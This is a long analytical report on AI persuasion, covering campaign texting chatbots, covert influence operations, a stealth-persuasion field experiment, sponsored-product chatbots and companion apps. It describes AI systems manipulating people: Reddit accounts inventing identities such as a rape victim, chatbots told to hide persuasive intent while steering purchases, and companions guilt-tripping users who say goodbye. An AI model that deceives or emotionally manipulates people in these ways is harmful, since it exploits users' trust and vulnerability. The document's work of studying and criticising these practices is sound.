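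Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, is more optimistic about how persuasion works, though not about its consequences. Binder argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interest and show them true evidence of it. Lyndon Johnson gained power as Democratic leader in the US Senate partly by treating all 203 committee seats as available to trade. Senators got seats they valued more, and Johnson gained influence even over those who disliked him. An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could find far more such deals.

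Binder replies that each deal may benefit the person who accepts it, but together the deals may give the AI, or whoever deploys it, more power than anyone wanted. A person who refuses loses the whole benefit and barely slows the process. Competing AIs might offer better terms, or a personal AI might negotiate for its user, but Binder fears that small advantages could grow until one system dominated.

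The claim that most persuasion already works this way is harder to accept. Binder supports it with a historical example, not measurements. The finding that made-up information did not help AI persuade people also supports it. But in the quiz experiment described earlier, where people earned money for correct answers, AI's lead over human persuaders was larger when it promoted a wrong answer than a right one. Although right answers left less room for improvement, the result still shows that AI can persuade people against their own interests when they cannot easily check what it tells them.

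### Six criteria

Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that seems wrong and asking whether it is. *Algorithmic seduction*, a paper on AI in marketing, identifies opacity, illusory consent and the exploitation of psychological vulnerability as such features. The cases above add misleading selection, one-sided benefit and pressure. Together, these features suggest six questions to ask about any adaptive influence system.

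| Criterion | Question | How the flu system could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of identity and goal | Does the target know that this is an AI, who operates it and what it wants them to do? | It poses as a nurse making a friendly call |
| Consent to profiling | Has the target agreed to the use of these facts for persuasion? | It uses family details the patient gave for another purpose |
| Truthfulness | Are the claims true, and do they give a fair picture overall? | It leaves out a medical reason for caution |
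| Interest served | Would the target, knowing the relevant facts, want this result? | It steers patients to a distant clinic that pays the operator |
| Vulnerability | Does the system avoid exploiting illness, fear, loneliness or youth? | It sends its most alarming message when a patient is most anxious |
| Ease of refusal | Can the target say no once, at no cost? | It keeps asking after a clear refusal |

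Passing one test does not make up for failing another. For example, Zaire knew who was targeting her and why, but the advertisements still worked. Vulnerability should be judged with particular care, because officials or experts can dismiss other people's choices by saying those people were manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is a special risk for people outside the elite.

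McKenna doubts that any list of conditions will settle political disputes. If a health service uses persuasive AI to promote a new vaccine, people who think the vaccine's risks outweigh its benefits will say that the system is neither truthful nor serving their interests, and people will then argue about the conditions too. The objection is strongest against those two conditions. Without deciding who is right about the vaccine, an auditor can still check whether the system identified itself, had permission to use the profile and stopped when someone said no.

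## What happens when persuasive AI is used in real politics?

In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used AI chatbots to talk with voters by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how campaigns give language models approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The models can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change voters' minds. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used the chatbots even though he is "personally pretty against AI" and wants to block data centres that local people oppose.

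In experiments, conversations with persuasive AI shifted voters' preferences by several points on a 100-point scale. The evidence from real politics is much more limited, and most of it suggests small effects, partly because few people ever start a conversation.

### Texting voters

Javaid (2026) reports in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person almost always writes the first text and the AI takes over when somebody replies. Convos, one company selling this service, tells campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* contrasts this with the usual campaign text, a block of information followed by a link. Convos also tells its clients which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often, according to Deseret News (2026).

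These services have some parts of an adaptive influence system, since they converse with each voter and record what they learn. The vendors do not describe training a model on which people changed their vote, and the secret ballot would prevent them from knowing.

The best-documented case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a political group aligned with the Democrats, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided and make the case for Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) quotes a text that disclosed that the sender was a "virtual assistant". Defend Our Courts told the station that more than 1.1 million people received texts and more than 10,000 replied, or about 0.9 per cent. Taylor won easily, but nobody can tell whether the chatbot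 contributed, because there was no randomly chosen group of undecided voters who got no texts.

Other vendors give higher figures. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told Javaid that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. The company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, only about one per 100 texts. The response rate and the conversation count can both be right if Vector texted each person roughly four to twelve times, or if it counts replies such as "stop" as responses.

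It is hard to know how many campaigns use these services because clients prefer to keep quiet about it. Santalucia says that some are guarding a competitive advantage and that nobody knows how the public will react. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and had reached about half of its target of more than 100 by July 2026. Political consultants mostly use AI behind the scenes. In a 2026 survey by their American trade association, AAPC (2026), 38 per cent named drafting proposals, presentations and internal documents as a valuable use, more than named any other.

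Some of the strongest critics sell ordinary texting services, so they have a commercial interest as well as an ethical one. Josh Justice of Peerly thinks it is unethical to use generative AI to talk to voters and that a disclaimer only partly helps. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win worries that a chatbot could give false information, or that someone could goad it into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. A few states already require campaigns to disclose in their first message that they are using AI.

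A more practical objection is that people dislike political texts. Stefanie Party, an Ohio voter who gets up to five a day, told Javaid that even if an AI were helpful, she would have no idea who was behind it. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports a similarly modest effect for ordinary texting.

### How many votes could texting move?

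One campaign told CBS News that 1.7 per cent of the voters it texted replied, according to Tadepalli. At that rate, a campaign that texts 100,000 voters would get replies from 1,700. If 10 to 20 per cent of them stay engaged, that leaves 170 to 340 people. If the conversation changes the votes of 5 to 10 per cent of those people, the campaign shifts about 9 to 34 votes.

The last assumption is generous for a well-known contest. The pro-Carney chatbot in the Canadian experiment barely reached 5 points, and each chatbot in the American presidential experiment probably shifted stated votes by 1 to 1.5 points. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

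| Case | Voters texted | Share who reply | Share of those who stay engaged | Votes changed among them | Votes moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 100,000 | 1.7% | 10–20% | 5–10% | 9–34 |
| Well-known candidates | 100,000 | 1.7% | 10–20% | 1–1.5% | 2–5 |
| Vector's reply rates | 100,000 | 5–10% | 10–20% | 5–10% | 25–200 |
| Wisconsin's reply rate | 1,100,000 | 0.9% | 10–20% (assumed) | 5–10% (assumed) | 50–200 |

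The calculation leaves out people who reply but soon stop. If the chatbot changed the votes of 1 per cent of them, the basic case would gain another 14 or 15 votes. Also, a voter who switches from one main candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes. But people who reply may already support the candidate, some of the effect will fade before election day, and the texts may irritate the 98,300 people who don't reply.

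Low reply rates also weaken the claim that AI persuasion is cheap. Simon cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. If each text costs 3 cents, the texts in the basic case cost $3,000, or about $90 to $350 per vote moved, excluding the cost of the AI.

### Foreign influence operations

Governments have also struggled to find an audience. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on groups in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT for covert influence operations. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because they were getting no replies from other people.

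These failures are only weak evidence about adaptive influence systems. A model writing posts and fake replies mostly produces generic messages, and isn't talking with a real person whose doubts it could answer. Also, OpenAI can report only the operations it catches.

In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) argues that serious operators may prefer to run freely available models on their own computers, because a company that hosts a model can detect and disrupt its misuse. As of January 2026, Olejnik knew of no state agency or platform that systematically identified large influence operations relying heavily on AI. If serious operators do avoid hosted models, the known cases probably over-represent careless ones.

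Olejnik expects much more from automated systems. In one scenario, a local candidate's system learns during a social media exchange that a voter cares more about schools than transport and reframes its argument about housing to match. The operation could run on a single laptop without leaving a clear trail. This is technically plausible, but the persuasive effects Olejnik cites come from experiments with recruited participants, and strangers on social media don't have to read the system's replies.

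### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose users mark comments that change their minds. They did not tell users that some of their opponents were AI. According to Linch, the AI accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. In an OpenAI test where paid raters judged arguments of the same type, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile.

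Linch finds the lies more striking than the ranking. The AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

The forum's moderators objected that its rules forbade undisclosed AI comments and that nobody had agreed to take part. The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, but after a public backlash they abandoned the study. Their defence is weak because anyone who answered the supposed rape victim was responding to an invented assault, and a distressed reader might have relied on the supposed counsellor.

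Linch also calls the study unethical, but argues that this makes it more realistic, since anyone using AI persuasion illegitimately will also deceive people. That is a fair point about interpreting the results, but it doesn't justify the experiment. We also can't tell from the results how much of the success came from the invented life stories and how much from the arguments. The results might not apply in other settings either, because people on this forum ask strangers to challenge them, while people who receive a campaign text or encounter a fake account on another platform have not.

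### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any conversation. The change affected conversations with many people at once, but it was so clumsy that users quickly noticed.

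Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler version. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice conversations and a choice of two models (DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5). To find users, they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

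- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- For 1,106 people, it had no such instruction.
- Another 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

The secret instruction told the model to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, money or taxes. It could then add one or two sentences about UBI, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to many everyday subjects. They paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

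Even so, the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had been in a conversation that mentioned UBI. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested questions about money, and by the end the share had risen to 60 per cent. They estimate that reaching 60 per cent would have taken 11 more weeks without these additions. The chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4 per cent of the stealth group's conversations.

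| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (SD), with plausible range | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical length of the AI's persuasive text per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
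| Increase in feeling that the AI was trying to persuade (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The stealth effect was only just distinguishable from zero, and weekly surveys showed no sign of it building up. The overt conversation's effect was about ten times larger. The researchers measured it immediately afterwards and cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so it is unclear whether the full effect lasted.

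Part of the gap exists because many people never encountered the argument. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's average effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives about 0.07 SD for those who heard the argument because of the instruction, which is still a fifth of the overt effect. Missed exposure therefore explains a factor of about two in the gap, and the weakness of the hidden messages explains a factor of about five. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention in a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

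Two further results fit this explanation. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose earlier conversations offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. When the researchers used a similar hidden instruction about social media and paid people to discuss it, opinions moved by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD of that shift remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can therefore work when the conversation stays on the topic.

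The stealth effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people who had conversations in which UBI could naturally come up in the day before that survey, being in the stealth group was associated with a shift of 0.099 SD, about three times the overall figure. This comparison is less reliable because it depends on what people chose to discuss after the experiment began.

The experiment probably overstates some real-world effects and understates others. The researchers paid people to keep using the chatbot, added features that steered them towards economics and picked an issue on which opinions move easily. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election. But the researchers kept the instruction mild and did not train the model to persuade, whereas a company could argue more forcefully or slant the sources its chatbot finds. Participants had used the service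 for only four weeks before the hidden persuasion began and had agreed to a study in which they might see persuasive information, so they may have been more wary than ordinary users. The experiment is good evidence about the effect of an occasional hidden aside on one policy, but much weaker evidence about what a company could do by slanting every political answer.

### When voters ask the chatbot

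The chatbot in the field experiment had to wait for a chance to bring up the election, but some voters now ask chatbots about elections themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles voter facing dozens of local contests, who photographed her ballot and asked Claude for help. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a June 2026 survey in which about half of US adults used AI chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily.

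Higher Ground Labs (2026), which invests in campaign technology for Democrats, reports a poll in which 15 per cent of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. It calls these voters a decisive share in close races, but that would be true only if the chatbots' answers changed enough votes in the same direction.

People other than the chatbot's owner can also influence these voters through its answers. Higher Ground Labs urges campaigns to supply accurate, detailed material to the sources that chatbots cite, such as local news sites, candidate statements and the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Practitioners who monitored answers during California's primary found that the leading models listed the candidates well. But some answers relied on old training data and discussed a candidate's 2020 presidential run without mentioning their current run for governor.

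Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the answers can also differ from one person to the next. The researchers studying this said it was too early to reach definitive conclusions about systematic bias. Fortune (2025) describes a study of 16 million chatbot answers about the 2024 election, which found that the traits models associated with each candidate shifted over time, possibly in response to the news. An outside observer would therefore find it hard to tell a deliberate slant from ordinary variation.

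Suppose a company steers an assistant that 30 million voters use and changes 0.1 per cent of their votes. That is 30,000 votes, about a thousand times as many as the most successful text campaign changes in the basic case above. We can't tell from the field experiment whether 0.1 per cent is realistic. Its result on the $1,500 payment, applied to 30 million people, would mean 300,000 changed votes, but the plausible range runs from a loss of 480,000 to a gain of 1.1 million. People also change their minds much more easily on that policy question than they do about candidates.

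A different estimate starts from the 15 per cent of voters who plan to ask a chatbot, which is 750,000 people in a state with 5 million voters. If a third of them use the same slanted assistant and it changes the votes of 1 per cent of that third, it moves 2,500 votes, enough to decide only a very close statewide race. Every figure here except the 15 per cent is an assumption, and some people who plan to ask a chatbot may not do it. In late September 2026, only 0.51 per cent of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent included a request for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. Either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the true effect could be close to zero.

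### Why hasn't the laboratory effect shown up?

Tadepalli argues that AI's persuasive power in studies does not carry over to the real world, largely because attention is hard to get, the problem Simon raises. A canvasser has to stop people from shutting the door, and a campaign chatbot has to get a reply. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, gives real-world impressions more weight than the experiments and judges, with moderate uncertainty, that AI is more persuasive than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional persuader.

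Tadepalli also looks for an effect in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of it. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

This part of the argument is weak. A generated advertisement is still a generic message, so we can infer little about conversation from its failure. Polling errors also have many other causes. Even the best outcome in the basic texting case is 34 votes per 100,000 people, or 0.03 percentage points, which is less than a hundredth of the polling error and too small to detect in election results. The reply rates are much better evidence for Tadepalli's view.

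One reply to the sceptics is that small effects can decide close races. Velez and colleagues accept this even for their own small result, and Olejnik thinks AI may well determine close contests. But elections decided by a few dozen votes are usually small, so a texting campaign has fewer voters to reach. A candidate with only 20,000 voters to text would move about 2 to 7 votes in the basic case. The argument is stronger for a widely used assistant, which could affect many races at once.

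Another reply is that successful persuasion might go unnoticed. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) notes that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign appeared to be behind in digital campaigning, and that its heavy use of online advertising and Cambridge Analytica became clear only afterwards. The most important uses of AI in 2026 may also come to light late. But the example also supports the sceptics, because later investigation found little reason to think that Cambridge Analytica's targeting had worked, so a technique that goes unnoticed may still have little effect.

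Most campaigns have not tried these systems, so reports that they have no effect may also be premature. PolitiFact found that the 2024 election did not bring the expected flood of AI misinformation, and that familiar methods were enough to mislead people. The chatbots of 2026 were better, and more campaigns used them. Wider use could still make each message less effective. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. Olejnik expects everyone involved in elections to adopt such tools soon, in which case the effects of rival chatbots might partly cancel out.

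Competition offers less protection against a company that controls a popular assistant, because the assistant's conversations are private. The company would risk losing customers if they noticed the attempts to persuade them. In the field experiment, the stealth group was slightly less willing than the control group to recommend the chatbot or keep using it (by 0.11 SD on each question). But the stealth group trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages during the eight weeks, so in a real election any loss of customers might come after the vote.

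## When does personalised selling become predatory?

A good shop assistant asks what a customer needs and rules out what won't suit, which saves the customer time comparing products. A chatbot can do the same with a catalogue of thousands. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, note that a conversation may help people put vague preferences into words and weigh up trade-offs. In their experiments, people who shopped with a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than people who used a search page, but they were no more confident that they had chosen well.

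The operator's interests begin to conflict with the customer's when it earns more from one product than from another. Suppose one pair of headphones suits a customer well and earns the operator £10, while a second pair suits them less well and earns £25. If the customer would buy the first pair 50 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent of the time, recommending the first earns £5 on average and the second £7.50. A system rewarded for earnings will recommend the second pair. This stops being the more profitable choice only if the bad advice costs the operator more than £2.50 on average in future business, which depends on the customer finding out.

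### Ranking, recommendation, persuasion and pricing

The operator can use its knowledge of a customer in several ways, and they raise different problems.

| Method | What the operator changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The order of the options | The more profitable headphones come first in the list |
| Recommendation | Which option the assistant presents as best for this customer | The assistant calls them the best match |
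| Persuasion | How the customer sees the options | The assistant praises them and dwells on the other pair's faults |
| Individual pricing | What this customer pays | The price goes up for someone whose old pair broke the day before a flight |

Persuasion changes what a customer wants to buy at a given price, while individual pricing means charging them more for what they already want. An operator that knows about the flight could do both.

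The assistant's questions can also steer a sale. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes an assistant that asks mainly about a feature on which the sponsored product does well. If an assistant selling headphones asks about battery life but never about comfort, the customer can answer truthfully and still get the wrong pair, even if the recommender has no information about the sponsorship. An auditor who checked only the final ranking would miss this influence. The paper uses simulated shoppers, so it shows only that the method is possible.

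### Choosing a book with a sponsored assistant

Salvi and colleagues tested ranking and persuasion on 2,012 American e-book readers in January and February 2026. Each person chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

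| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

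The score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Swapping the search page for a chatbot made little difference by itself. The share of sponsored choices more than doubled when the chatbot had instructions to persuade, with similar results for all five models. Only 22.3 per cent of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, as did 14.6 per cent of those whose chatbot had instructions to hide its intent.

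The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels and a warning. Labels may have helped a little, but the difference could be due to chance, since the standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The labelled and unlabelled groups also took part in different months, which weakens the comparison. Even so, the labelled persuader steered far more people than the unlabelled search page did. The researchers suspect that people noticed the labels but did not take them into account when judging the chatbot's advice.

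The models steered people toward sponsored books in large part by making the alternatives look worse. They wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books and attached caveats to the other books far more often. These caveats and flat descriptions of the other books were the tactics most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. The models rarely fabricated claims, so a check for false claims would miss most of the steering.

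These results show that a chatbot can divert customers, but not that the customers were worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average about as suitable as the rest. People could also swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. But more than 60 per cent of people in every group preferred the dollar, although the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so many participants probably didn't care much which book they chose.

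When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share of participants keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups. The researchers had also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, a defence that ordinary shoppers have. A real seller, however, could match sponsored products to each customer, which might steer them more effectively than the random choice did.

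### Advertising in ChatGPT and Meta AI

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 20,000 advertisers in late August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries in October.

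Adults on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, a low-cost plan, may see a labelled advertisement below an answer. OpenAI promises in *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, that advertisers cannot alter answers or read chats. However, OpenAI's own advertising system does use the chats. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that a language model interprets the conversation and proposes advertisements, separately from the system that writes the reply. If personalisation is on, past chats and memory can also affect the choice. OpenAI's guide for businesses, also called *Ads in ChatGPT*, says that advertisers can ask the system to optimise for conversions, such as purchases.

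ChatGPT's advertising therefore combines a profile with optimisation for an effect. It lacks a chatbot that argues for the product, the feature that made the difference in the book experiment. This could change if people talk to sales agents through advertisements. According to OpenAI's help page, users can message an advertiser with questions while deciding on a purchase, but OpenAI does not specify whether a person or an AI replies. An AI seller could use the persuasive chatbot's tactics on customers who had already shown interest.

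How often ChatGPT shows advertisements depends heavily on the question. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports a July test by SE Ranking, a company that sells advertisement tracking, in which 26 per cent of 50,006 commercial prompts produced an advertisement. Ordinary conversations would probably produce fewer. About one in seven of the advertisements was no closer in meaning to its own prompt than to a random prompt, so the matching was still crude.

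Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise content and advertisements across its apps. Over a billion people were using Meta AI each month. The Keyword's *Meta to use AI interactions to personalize ads* reports that they could opt out only by not using the chatbot. However, BetaNews' *Get ready to see more targeted ads on Facebook* quotes Meta's promise not to use topics such as philosophical beliefs or trade union membership for advertising.

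A Japanese government working group has confirmed that Meta uses adults' chats with Meta AI for advertising, according to 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用* (2026). Gangwar's *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (2026) describes how people's activity on other companies' sites and apps also shapes the chatbot's replies. Users can turn off this personalisation, but Meta still collects the data.

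Information can also reach other companies through trackers. A study by IMDEA, a Spanish research institute, found that six of nine chatbots passed chat titles or links to trackers. It also found that rejecting cookies left 80.8 per cent of third-party services active (Rijo, 2026, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*).

### When a companion won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and many earn more the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye message.

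| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average for the first five apps. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the only one of the six without paid extras. This fits the idea that revenue encourages the tactic, but Flourish is only one app. We also do not know whether the companies wrote such replies into their systems or the models picked them up in training or from user-created characters.

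In an experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. After a neutral reply, they stayed for 16 seconds on average. When Jessie replied that it wanted "to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. When it replied "I exist solely for you", they stayed for 42 seconds. The paper reports that engagement increased by up to 14 times, but even the most effective reply added only about 82 seconds and three or so messages.

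Curiosity explained much of the success of "one more thing", while the other tactics made people angry enough to write back. Enjoyment did not keep people in the conversation. Guilt had no detectable role, perhaps because people had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

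Manipulative goodbyes carry a commercial risk. In a further experiment, they made people more inclined to stop using the app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A company that tested its goodbyes would therefore probably stop using guilt but keep messages that arouse curiosity, such as "one more thing". That message kept people in the conversation longest, and only 4 per cent of those who continued writing after it reacted negatively.

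### Four weeks of relationship-seeking AI

A month of daily contact gives attachment more time to grow. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers directly adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B to vary its behaviour in small steps, from cold and formal to warm, talking about its supposed feelings and trying to build a relationship.

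| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found it, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging people found it, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Helpfulness | No detectable difference |
| Emotional and social health after a month | No detectable difference |

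The relationship-seeking AI's appeal wore off, but people who used it still found parting from it harder and wanted more AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues looked for individuals who came to like the AI less while wanting it more, a pattern they treat as a sign of developing dependence. They estimate that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking AI, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. The first figure is statistically fragile, and the pattern is not a clinical diagnosis.

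People were most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking AI. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from neutral to that level.

The trial involved no selling, but its results suggest when an operator could exploit attachment. Sadness at parting rose most in the final week, as people were about to lose daily access. A company that charged for continued access could ask for money at that point. The relationship-seeking AI also made people slightly more comfortable sharing personal information, which could give the operator more to tailor its next offer with.

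### A loan for a lonely customer

Suppose Ruth, recently widowed, talks to a companion app every evening. She has told it that she is lonely and owes her energy supplier £600. The supplier would accept 12 interest-free payments of £50. The app's operator earns nothing from that plan, but gets £30 if Ruth takes out a £600 loan from a partner at 40 per cent annual interest. She would repay about £717 over the year, which is £117 more than under the plan.

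The system drafts two replies. The first explains the payment plan and then mentions the loan, and 5 per cent of customers like Ruth would take the loan after reading it. The second leaves out the plan and tells her how much better she will sleep once she has paid the bill. Everything in it may be true, and 20 per cent would take the loan. If commission is the only reward, the first reply is worth £1.50 on average and the second £6, so the system sends the second.

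| Fact | Ordinary selling | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the information | Ruth asks for help comparing loans | She mentioned the debt while talking about her husband's death |
| Alternatives | The app tells her about the free plan | The operator's system has the plan on record and leaves it out |
| Timing | The offer comes when she asks | It comes at 1 a.m., when she is frightened |
| Relationship | The offer names the lender and carries a label | The companion pleads with her to accept |
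| Affordability | She can manage the repayments | She will have to borrow again to make them |
| Refusal | One "no" ends the matter | The offer returns the next evening |

The offer becomes predatory when the operator uses Ruth's distress or attachment to get her to accept a deal she would refuse if she knew the alternative. Leaving out the plan costs her £117, and the timing and the pleading make her less likely to look for it. Her loneliness and debt alone do not make the offer predatory. A cheaper loan could help someone paying 80 per cent interest elsewhere, and refusing to sell to people in difficulty would deny them choices others have. A lender's website may also leave out rival offers without exploiting anyone, because visitors know whose website it is.

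A £15 monthly subscription to the companion can be fair or exploitative. If Ruth enjoys the conversations and knows the price, she is paying for company. But if the operator has designed the companion to act reluctant when she leaves, and asks for payment when she says goodnight, it is charging her to relieve distress that it helped to cause. The operator also has little basis for promising that the subscription will make her less lonely, since a month of using relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on social health.

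This kind of pressure extends beyond purchases. An opinion piece in Stuff gives the hypothetical example of an exhausted nurse with money troubles who asks an employer's chatbot whether to accept extra shifts at reduced pay.

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) would keep advertisements out of Ruth's conversation if the system recognised her situation, because they exclude chats that reveal grief, loneliness, emotional dependence or serious financial hardship, although a passing reference does not necessarily count. Elsewhere in ChatGPT, approved lenders may advertise personal loans in the United States. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how a model can reliably recognise what is sensitive among billions of personal questions. Ruth might, for example, mention her debt once in a long conversation about gardening. A rule about where advertisements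 appear also does not settle whether the system could use what she said to choose an advertisement for a different chat the next day.

### Choice, competition and trust

OpenAI defends advertising partly on the grounds that it helps pay for the free plan, and that people who dislike ads can subscribe or accept fewer free messages (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). This is a good defence of labelled advertisements, because users can see what they are opting out of. It is a weaker defence of persuasion inside the advice itself, which fewer than one in four people noticed in the book experiment when it was unlabelled.

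Competition is another part of the defence. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI argues that advertisements help small businesses reach customers who might never have found them. That is plausible, but the order of the advertisements depends partly on how much each business bids, and OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum of $3 to $5 per click. If one click in 20 led to a sale, a business paying those amounts would spend $60 to $100 per customer. Since September 2026, OpenAI has also stated in its policy that it may decline advertisements that conflict with its own competitive position.

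The industry's best argument is that a company that depends on returning customers has a reason to keep their trust. OpenAI promises that advertisements will not influence answers and that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. In March it reported no impact on its measures of consumer trust, but gave no figures. The incentive to be honest works only if customers find out when they have been cheated. Experiments suggest that being caught harms a company, since people valued their books less after learning about the sponsorship and were more inclined to leave an app that manipulated them.

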